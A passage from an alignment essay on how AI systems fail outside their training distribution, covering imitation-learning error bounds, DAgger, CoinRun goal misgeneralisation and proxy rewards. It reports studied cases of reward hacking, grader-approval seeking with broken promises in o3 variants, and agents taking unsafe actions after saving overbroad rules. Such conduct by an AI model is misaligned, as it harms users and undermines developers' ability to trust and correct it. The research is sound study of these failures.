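Shah's outer criterion and Wentworth's π* both use the training distribution. Hubinger's footnote requires the lowest possible loss on the states the system actually meets. Shah's deployment criterion is similar but averages over the states the system is likely to meet. Ngo's "could ever encounter" corresponds to R, and Shah's reading of infinite data as all possible distributions corresponds to S.

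| Scope | Can anyone check it before use? | Does it exclude the lava-crossing robot? | Does it depend on the policy? | Does it demand more than safety needs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | Yes, by sampling | No | Only if the system's actions generate the training states | No, and often too little |
| States actually met | No | Only if the robot meets lava | Yes | Only if it demands optimal loss |
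| States it could reach | Only for a given list of environments | Only if the list includes lava | No | Often |
| Every state | Not by testing alone | Yes | No | Yes |

The training distribution is arguably the most practical scope, because developers can sample from it and correct what they find. For R, they can do this only for the environments they have listed. Alice's list had dirt paths and lawns but no lava, so she would have certified the lava-crossing robot under R as well. Widening the scope would not have helped her unless she had a reason to think of lava. The best argument for S is that it doesn't require this foresight. But no finite set of tests covers S, so a certificate would need a proof or a bridge assumption.

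If a definition covers only the states a system actually meets, the result depends on the system's policy, which affects what those states are. The soda-can robot that always waits can pass despite having a disastrous rule for low batteries, while a robot that has the same rule but searches for cans would fail. This result is a fair record of harm done, but a poor guide to how a robot would act in states it has so far avoided. Finnveden describes a more worrying version, in which people act on an AI system's predictions of what a camera will record. The system might get its lowest loss from predictions that lead people to make the world as predictable as possible. It would then score well partly by changing the states on which it is judged.

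R avoids this by allowing for any policy, but it includes states that the system would never seek out or could not bring about. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* includes a narrower definition, tied to a particular AI system and how people use it. Under this definition, a way of assigning rewards is outer aligned if outcomes would be good enough when that system maximised the reward as well as it could. The reward needn't lead to good outcomes under a more powerful optimiser. This restriction is reasonable, but it means that a reward judged outer aligned may stop being so if the system becomes more capable. A commenter on Hubinger's definitions gave the example of a weak robot whose only objective is to beat someone at chess. It is harmless because all it can do is make good moves, but a stronger robot with the same objective might drug its opponent's tea.

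Criteria that cover every state in S are the most demanding. S includes situations that will never occur and some with no good option, such as a robot with lava on all sides, where no action can score well unless the loss measures only how far an action falls short of the best one available. Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, objects to aiming for complete and precise inner alignment, which he considers unnecessary and very hard. He points out that humans did not acquire their values by adopting a robust grading procedure as their goal. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), in a notice of the essay, describes the strategy he criticises as capturing what people want almost perfectly in a loss function, training an AI system on it, and getting the system to care about nothing else. If Turner is right, a system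 could be safe even if neither its reward nor its learned objective was correct in every state.

Shah's weaker version keeps a wide scope but lowers the standard in deployment from good behaviour to the absence of catastrophe. A robot that stops at the edge of any terrain it doesn't recognise can meet that standard on a lava map without knowing the right reward for lava. But it has to recognise that the terrain is new, which the robots with a three-category classifier often failed to do. Stopping also has to be safe, which it may not be for a car on a motorway.

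## Imitation learning: errors that lead to new states

In the lava example, someone moved the robot to a map it had not trained on. A system can also reach new states through its own mistakes, even if nothing in its surroundings has changed. The standard example is imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's demonstrations.

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Developers record the states an expert visits and the action the expert takes in each, then train a policy to predict the action from the state. For a car, the records might pair camera images with a human driver's steering. A common measure of success is ε, the average probability, over the states the expert visits, that the policy picks a different action. This is an on-distribution criterion, defined over the expert's distribution of states. Once the policy is driving, however, its own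 actions affect which states come next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can then compound, and gave a bound on how much worse than the expert the policy can perform, which grows with the square of the task's length.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the expert visits at step t. These probabilities average ε, so they add up to Tε.

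Now let the learner and the expert start in the same state, with the same luck in traffic and everything else. They stay together until the learner first chooses a different action. The probability that this happens at step t is at most ε_t, because up to then the learner has met only states the expert meets too. After that, the learner may be in states that the expert never showed, where ε gives no information about its behaviour. At worst, step t and every later step cost 1 where the expert's would have cost 0, which makes T − t + 1 steps in all. Writing J for expected total cost, π for the learner and π* for the expert,

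J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ_t ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ_t ε_t = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be at most Tε, or 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is the most any policy can cost in 100 steps, so the bound gives no guarantee for a policy that agrees with the expert 99 per cent of the time. A controller that steers five times a second takes 100 steps in 20 seconds.

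The error rate on familiar states still limits how often the learner leaves the expert's path. If that rate is ε, the probability of leaving the path at any point in a run of T steps is at most Tε. In Lavaland, by contrast, the robot's perfect training record gave Alice no limit on how often it would meet lava.

### A road and a ditch

Quadratic growth can occur in a world with just two states, road and ditch, and two actions, going straight and turning. Going straight keeps the car where it is, and turning moves it to the other state. A step has a cost of 1 if it ends in the ditch and 0 otherwise. The expert always goes straight on the road, so its total cost is zero and the demonstrations contain no ditch states.

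Suppose the cloned policy turns by mistake with probability ε at each step on the road. In the ditch it goes straight, since that is the only action it has been trained to copy. The probability that it is in the ditch after t steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is roughly tε when tε is small. Summing this over a run of T steps gives an expected cost of about T²ε/2. With ε = 0.001, the expected cost is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the cost.

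This is about half the bound, because a late error leaves fewer steps in the ditch. The expected cost reaches the full T²ε only if all the errors come at the start. If the first stretch of road looks different from the rest, a policy could err there with probability Tε and never again, which still averages ε per step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, one run in ten goes into the ditch at the start and stays there for all 100 steps, so the expected cost is 10.

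Sequence prediction can have the same problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor receives the correct previous output as input during training, but its own previous output in use. In this example, each error makes the following outputs wrong until a second error cancels it. With an error rate of 0.001 in training, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 outputs.

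### Letting the learner choose the states

More demonstrations of the same kind would not put the ditch in the data. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects data from the learner's own runs:

1. The expert drives, and developers train a first policy on the recorded actions.
2. The current policy drives, and the expert labels every state it visits with the action the expert would have taken there.
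3. Developers add these labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. They repeat the second and third steps for many rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the second stage, the expert may also choose the action on a random share of the steps, and this share usually shrinks from round to round. This helps when early policies are so poor that they spend their runs in states a better policy would never visit.

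In the two-state world, the cloned policy enters the ditch in about 10% of 100-step runs. The expert labels the ditch state with the action "turn", and the next policy learns to drive out. If this policy still errs with probability 0.001 in each state, its expected cost over 100 steps is 0.1, compared with 4.9 for the cloned policy.

The guarantee rests on a second bound. Let ε now be the error rate on the states the learner itself visits, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Consider a mixed driver that follows the learner for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Handing one more step to the learner raises the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the two disagree at that step. Going from no learner steps to T of them therefore gives

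J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The number u is smaller when errors are easier to recover from. In the two-state world it is 1, because the expert drives out of the ditch on the next step. If the ditch had no exit, u could be as large as T and the bound would again be T²ε. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small if, within a few steps of an error, the expert returns to the states it would normally have visited. DAgger's theoretical advantage therefore depends on errors being reversible. The procedure also needs an expert who can label the new states in time.

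After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one policy in DAgger's sequence has an expected cost of at most J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the lowest average error that any single candidate policy could have achieved on the states from all N rounds. This guarantee is relative to the expert, whose own mistakes DAgger doesn't correct. It also depends on the set of candidate policies. If no candidate can copy the expert both on the road and in the ditch, ε_N stays large however many rounds the developers run. The proof also assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss, which neural network training doesn't usually have. The guarantee covers only the states the learner reaches in its training environment, so a kart that trains on one track has no guarantee on another.

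Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. A human supplied the steering, and the learner was a linear function of a small image of the screen. Cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstrations, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually mixes in newly trained policies, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, which used about one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell by round 5 and never fell by round 15.

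In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy often got stuck against one. DAgger's policies reached those positions during training and learned to get out. Mario travelled about 2,980 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250, when the learner had full control from the second round on, and 3,030 when the planner's share of control halved each round. With full control, the early data was filled with images of Mario stuck in the same place.

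The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where DAgger reached 85.5 per cent character accuracy, compared with 83.6 per cent for ordinary supervised training. In this task, a mistake can affect the next decision only through the previous predicted letter, because the rest of the input is the image of the new letter.

### When length does no harm

In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved that, under certain conditions, cloning with the logarithmic loss avoids the quadratic dependence on task length. Researchers had long taken the quadratic bound as a reason to avoid cloning for long tasks. The logarithmic loss at a step is −log π(a|s), where a is the action the expert took in state s. It is 0.7 if the policy gave that action a probability of one half and 6.9 if it gave it one in a thousand. Summed over a demonstration, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability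 that the policy would make all the expert's choices in that run. Minimising it therefore fits whole runs, which lets the proof avoid adding up errors step by step.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. With n demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the learner's distribution over runs and the expert's is at most 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the same bound applies to the probability that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run. The run length T doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.0034,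 whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

If the total loss in a run is at most R, the expected extra loss is at most R times this probability. For a mathematics problem that a grader marks right or wrong at the end, R is 1, so the bound doesn't depend on the length of the solution. In the ditch world R is T, so the bound is 0.34 for 100 steps and grows in proportion to T.

The older bound also multiplies the probability of departure, at most Tε, by the loss over the remaining steps, at most T, but it holds ε fixed as T grows. The 2024 result instead fixes the number of demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more labelled actions, so the error per step can fall as T rises. A departure probability of 0.0034 allows an average error of about 0.000034 per step over 100 steps, but only a tenth of that over 1,000. A developer who knows only that the measured ε on the expert's states is 0.001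 must still use the T²ε bound.

The set of candidate policies also has to stay the same size as runs get longer, as it does when one network chooses the action at every step. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| would grow in proportion to T.

### Imperfect candidates and imperfect experts

The expert may not be among the candidates, for instance when a small language model imitates a large one or a robot lacks information that its human demonstrator had. Rohatgi and colleagues show that dependence on length then returns. In one of their constructions, one candidate is very close to the expert, but minimizing the logarithmic loss selects another whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor proportional to T. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001, the selected one's could be on the order of 0.1 over 1,000 steps. The selection can be even worse, because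 a candidate that gives zero probability to a single recorded action has infinite loss, however good it is otherwise.

Modifying the loss can remove this extreme case. But Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that sums per-step losses must have a factor of order T in the worst case, even if the method queries the expert during training. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this factor, and a known estimator does avoid it, but it is impractical to compute. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor by much for one simple family of models.

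Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert that acts correctly with probability 1 − η at each step and at random otherwise. The learner has to do as well as the expert would without the random actions. If it learns only from recorded runs, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow like (1 − η)^(−T), where T is the number of steps in a run. Intuitively, a single random action may take a run off the correct route, and the learner then sees nothing of the later part of that route. When η is 5 per cent, only about one run in 170 has no random actions in 100 steps, and about one in 28,500 has none in 200.

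If the learner can instead run its own policy and ask the noisy expert about the states it reaches, the number of rounds grows no faster than the square of T. Sriraman and colleagues tested a method of this kind on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems. The method was competitive with cloning when the expert was clean and much better when the expert was noisy.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

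All these bounds that start from recorded demonstrations count any disagreement with the expert as an error. That works for pressing a button or choosing a word, but a learner that predicts a steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a case where, with enough data, a learner's actions can get arbitrarily close to the expert's, yet the disagreement rate is still 1. The bound T²ε is then T², which is uninformative. The 2024 result also fails, because the Hellinger distance counts a near miss as a complete mismatch too.

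For such actions, error is naturally measured by its size, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the average error on the expert's states is small, but the error when the learned policy runs is larger by a factor of at least about 1.05^T, up to a fixed limit. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The limit keeps the result consistent with the older bounds, since the total loss over a run can't exceed T.

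The systems in the construction return to rest after a disturbance, with or without the expert's control. But the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which of two systems it is controlling, and each system's expert makes corrections that would destabilise the other. Applying no control would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. Any simple, smooth policy that imitates well will destabilise one of the two systems, where small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy.

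Exponential error growth can sometimes be avoided. The proof covers policies that vary smoothly with the current state and add at most a fixed kind of noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less with a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, and less again when the policy committed to four or eight actions at a time. If the system is unstable when left alone, no policy learned only from demonstrations avoids exponential error growth in the worst case. Plain cloning works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the usual route.

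Developers can create that spread on purpose by adding noise to the expert's actions during recording. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that this can provide enough examples near the route that developers don't need to query the expert repeatedly. Noise does harm in the model of Sriraman and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. In a control system, small disturbances lead to nearby states from which the expert steers back, whereas in the worst case of Sriraman and colleagues, a noisy action makes the rest of the run useless.

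The results differ in what they hold fixed and in what they measure:

| Result | Main assumption | Effect of more steps, T |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate ε on the expert's states | Extra cost of up to T²ε |
| Ross and colleagues | Error rate ε on the learner's states, recovery cost u | Extra cost of up to uTε |
| Foster, Block and Misra | Expert among the candidates, logarithmic loss | No increase in demonstrations needed if the total cost has a fixed limit |
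| Rohatgi and colleagues | Expert not among the candidates | Squared distance from the expert up to about T times the best candidate's, even with a modified loss |
| Sriraman and colleagues | Noisy expert, recorded runs only | Exponential growth in demonstrations needed |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, simple smooth policy | Exponential growth of small errors, up to a limit |

### Language models that copy other models

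Developers often train a language-model agent on the recorded work of a stronger one. An early mistake stays in the agent's work history and so remains part of its input. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far such agents drift from their expert when fixing software bugs. They ran two students trained this way and their expert 50 times each on ten problems, converted each history into a vector of numbers and compared the distributions turn by turn. The distance between student and expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, while different samples of the expert's own runs stayed close together. This measure doesn't separate harmful differences from harmless differences in style.

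Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to let the student begin a task and hand it to the expert at a random turn. The student then trains only on the expert's part of the runs that end in a working fix. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, a student trained on 961 such runs and 961 ordinary demonstrations solved 39.0 per cent, 4.6 percentage points more than with 2,000 ordinary demonstrations. The best mixture reached 40.0 per cent, but also training on the student's own turns reduced this to 31.8 per cent, barely above the starting student's 31.2. The useful data combined states from the student with actions from the expert, as in DAgger. But DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to this method, because the expert finishes every run and so determines many of the states.

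Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original DAgger in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. A random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts at each turn, the teacher labels every state, and the teacher's share of turns shrinks during training. With DAgger, their smaller student solved 27.3 per cent of the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks they could run, compared with 22.9 per cent after cloning. The larger student solved 29.8 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent after cloning. They also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in states the student had reached by itself. With cloning, this divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126, so further training on the teacher's states eventually made the student worse at imitating the teacher in states it reached itself. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near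 0.10.

Giving the student full control from the start also had a drawback, as it did for Mario. Li and colleagues compared their method with one in which the student acts at every turn and the teacher only scores its choices. After 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 9 of 100 held-out tasks with full control and 12 with DAgger. The difference is small, but it fits their explanation that weak students spend early runs in states from which they can learn little.

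The size of the expert's correction may also matter. *Projected Distillation* (2026) analyses training on corrected answers and derives a drift term. This term grows in proportion to an answer's length when each correction changes only a few tokens (the word fragments a model writes), and with the square of the length when each correction rewrites the whole answer. The analysis assumes a reward for every token, whereas the software benchmark scores only the finished fix.

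## CoinRun: two goals that agree in training

A cloned driver reaches the ditch only if it makes errors. But a system with a perfect training record can still fail in a new situation, because the goal it learned matched the intended one only by coincidence. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses the video game CoinRun, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still explains the problem with it.

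### The experiment

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent, a neural network that receives only the image on the screen, starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of points, and reaching it gives 10 points and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the far right of every training level, next to a wall, and trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. It learned to reach the coin reliably. They then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

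Let R be a reward of 10 for first touching the coin, and R′ a reward of 10 for first reaching the right end. Let V^R(π; θ) be the expected total reward of policy π on level θ. On a training level, the two events happen at the same step, so

V^R(π; θ) = V^R′(π; θ) for every policy π and every training level θ.

If Langosco and colleagues had rewarded the agent for reaching the right end (R′) instead of the coin (R), it would have received the same rewards in training, and training with the same random numbers would have produced the same network. A perfect training score is therefore equally good evidence for either goal. On a level with the coin in the middle, an agent that runs past it to the right end gets 0 under R and 10 under R′. Unlike Alice's reward in Lavaland, which left out lava, R is still correct on the new levels, but it no longer affects the network because training has stopped.

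### Which goal the network learns

The rewards don't determine which goal the network learns, so something else about the training process must determine it. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal or that yield reward more often.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show how a small initial preference can grow. They model a network as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight w_i. Let r* be the highest expected training reward of any policy in the mixture, and r̄ the average over the mixture. If policies 1 and 2 both earn r*, gradient ascent changes the logarithm of w_1/w_2 at the rate

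(w_1 − w_2) · (r* − r̄).

This is positive if policy 1 starts with more weight and some weight remains on worse policies. If running right starts with a weight of 0.3 and seeking the coin with 0.1, their ratio starts at 3 to 1 and keeps growing, although both policies earn the maximum reward. Real training also changes the policies themselves, so the model illustrates one possible mechanism and can't predict what a particular network will learn.

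Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then trained most of them to reach a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Using a single score per object for each agent, they could predict which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

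An earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues had the opposite result for colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 counted runs. A developer therefore can't assume that networks in general learn to follow one kind of feature over another.

### Skill without the intended goal

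The CoinRun agent misses the coin while still avoiding obstacles and enemies on its way to the right, unlike an agent that misses it by falling into a pit. Langosco and colleagues also tested the agent with an end wall it could pass through. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the wall was not its target either.

Their training method also produces a critic, a component that predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different proxies, and someone who inspected only the critic would have misjudged where the agent was going.

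Langosco and colleagues distinguish skill from incompetence by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing a goal or if it is following a simple mechanical rule. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent gets low reward but a goal explains its path better than a mechanical rule does. In a gridworld check, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for a policy that wandered at random from unfamiliar starting points. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, for example after brief retraining. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally.

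When an agent has learned the wrong goal, its skill can make the outcome worse. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that chose wrong orders, the agent followed the new partner and scored far below a random policy.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate alone doesn't show how far it ignores the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with displaced coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a baseline that chose at random between moving right, up-right and down-right got it in 55.50 per cent. With so many levels, the gap is too large to be chance, but better obstacle avoidance could explain it.

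In a cleaner control, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and had the same trained agent play. It earned nearly the same rewards as when the coin was visible, so it was collecting coins by accident. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that treated it as invisible, so the coin may have influenced that agent somewhat.

### Moving some of the coins

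Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly in a growing share of the training levels. Random placement in just 2 per cent of levels made an agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares increased this further.

This is surprising given how little those levels add to the average reward. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 10 points on 2 per cent of levels, or an average of 0.2 points per level. If it hits 55.5 per cent of displaced coins by accident, as Armstrong and colleagues' baseline did, the average loss is about 0.09. An agent that ignores the coin could therefore average 9.9 out of 10 in training.

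A long training run can still provide enough signal. A level lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 attempts, about 4,000 of them with a displaced coin. Each time the agent misses such a coin, it gets none of the 10 points.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the training levels was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the test levels. No training level had a coin in the left or middle, so the test included states outside the training support. The agent's success in those states depended on how the network generalised from coin positions near the right end to positions farther away.

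The same remedy, varying the position of the goal in training, took more variation to work in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. When they trained it with the cheese placed at varying positions in a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

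Designers also have to vary the right feature during training. In another game, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, avoid monsters and pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. Shah and colleagues think it is a core difficulty to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety.

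### Giving more weight to levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, have the training process look for the informative levels itself. The regret of a policy on a level is the reward it misses there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ordinary training finds only a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, that policy may pursue the proxy whenever the separating levels make up no more than ε of the total. Minimax-regret training instead minimizes the policy's largest regret on any level. In CoinRun, an adversary would choose levels where the agent runs past the coin, which raises the average reward lost by ignoring it from at most 0.2 points to 10. Because the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy does as well as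 possible on every level, so its largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of this optimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of them. Unlike the bound C · ε, this guarantee doesn't get worse as the mixture changes.

The methods estimate regret, store the levels where it is high and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training in three gridworlds similar to those of Langosco and colleagues. Agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy unless the separating levels made up at least about 10 per cent of the total in two games and 1 per cent in the third, so the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. The strongest regret method, which also made edited copies of stored levels, succeeded in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

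That method used the true best score for each level, which developers seldom know. They can instead use the highest score any attempt has reached so far, but this failed in a game that rewards opening chests with keys. In most training levels, keys were scarce and collecting them was a good proxy, while the separating levels had more keys than chests. The agent rarely got a high score on those levels by chance, so its estimated regret was too low, and the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

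The designers don't need to know the proxy or which levels separate it from the true goal. But they must be able to produce such levels in training, and the reward must be correct on those levels. Regret training would not have helped Alice with her written reward even if she had added lava maps, because driving through lava has no regret under that reward. If the initial levels never separate the goals, regret training can succeed only if its edits create some that do.

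Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid needing new rewards. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, used unlabelled images from 50 test levels to form two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right end. After a person picked the correct candidate, the agent trained on it and got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. Maximising the average of the two candidates instead got the coin in 65.42 per cent. The method still needs images of the new situation before the agent acts in it.

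### Language-model agents

The early CoinRun results came from small networks trained on a single game. Shah and colleagues gave an early example with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten arithmetic examples with two unknown variables, in which the model asked for their values. Given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?"

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close analogue of CoinRun by training language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems where the correct answer was always option A. After this training, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on a test with shuffled options fell from 82 to 31 per cent, and it chose A on 94 per cent of questions, up from 26 per cent. Some models still worked out the right answer before choosing A. For Qwen2.5-3B, a judge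 model found this in 66 per cent of test answers, but a simpler check for the correct number found it in only 19 per cent. Larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut. Further training with shuffled options helped unevenly, and in two runs a smaller Qwen model still chose A on about 84 per cent of questions from other subjects.

The wrong goal can also affect intermediate steps without changing the answer much. In *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents learned to use web search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics problems. Every factual question in training carried an irrelevant tag. When Yang and colleagues put one of these tags on school mathematics problems, the rate of web searches rose from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent. Tags on the mathematics problems had no comparable effect on the agents'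 use of code, which they had not learned to use well. Penalising tool calls that a judge model rated unnecessary removed nearly all the extra searches.

Agents can also generalise too broadly from a single session, without further training. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. The agents saved notes for later sessions, usually as standing rules, though a rule limited to the chore would have produced the same behaviour during it. In simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details, two Claude models with these notes took unsafe actions in 35 to 81 per cent of runs, compared with under 1 per cent without notes.

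More varied training may not separate the goals if the proxy is the grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave the copies tasks they could complete only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

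As long as the grader is right, seeking its approval earns the same reward as doing what the developers want, however varied the tasks. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove the related result that even perfect feedback in training cannot guarantee an honest system if the feedback depends only on behaviour. Minimax-regret training has the same limit, because a model that always satisfies the grader has no regret by the grader's scores. If the grader is wrong, its scores favour the model that seeks approval over the one that does what the developers want.

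## Proxy rewards: optimisation that changes which states are visited

A proxy reward, such as a grader's score, can fail once a system starts to optimise it, even if it usually agrees with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated motorway that self-driving cars share with human drivers. The designers want short commutes but reward the cars for average speed, which is reasonable in ordinary traffic because higher speeds go with shorter commutes. However, a policy trained to maximise average speed makes a car stop on the on-ramp and stay there. Average speed rises because traffic on the motorway no longer has to make room for merging cars, but the drivers stuck on the ramp never finish their commutes.

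In this case the policy's own actions led to the new states; nobody added lava or moved a coin. A cloned driver also brings about new states, but by mistake, whereas this policy went to them because the proxy was highest there. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so checking the proxy against human driving revealed almost nothing about that situation.

### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

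Laidlaw and colleagues define a good proxy relative to a reference policy, which on the motorway imitates a standard model of human driving. Let d_ref(s, a) be the share of time in which the reference is in state s and takes action a. Let J(π, R) be the average reward of policy π, and σ_R the standard deviation of the reward under d_ref. The true reward R and the proxy R̃ can then go on the same scale:

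Z = (R − J(ref, R)) / σ_R and Z̃ = (R̃ − J(ref, R̃)) / σ_R̃.

Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. The proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if

Σ d_ref · Z · Z̃ = r, with r > 0.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference, so J(π, R) < J(ref, R). A proxy is hackable if at least one of its optimal policies does this.

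The requirement that r be positive excludes rewards that were never reasonable stand-ins, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. A mediocre policy doesn't count as hacking unless it earns less true reward than the reference policy, in which case the designers would have done better to keep the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this definition with an earlier one, under which a proxy is unhackable only if it matches the true reward up to scaling, which almost no real proxy does.

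Correlation is an on-distribution criterion, because it weights each state and action by how often the reference produces it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's average squared error under the reference is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then its correlation r with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. But the two rewards can still differ by any amount on states and actions the reference rarely or never produces.

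### From a proxy gain to a true gain

Suppose a new policy raises the average of Z̃ from 0 to g̃, so that g̃ is its proxy gain in standard deviations. The designers want to know its true gain g, the new average of Z. The first step is to write the proxy as

Z̃ = r · Z + E,

where E is whatever part of the proxy the true reward doesn't account for. Under the reference, E has an average of 0, is uncorrelated with Z and has a variance of 1 − r², since Z̃ has a variance of 1 and r · Z supplies r² of it.

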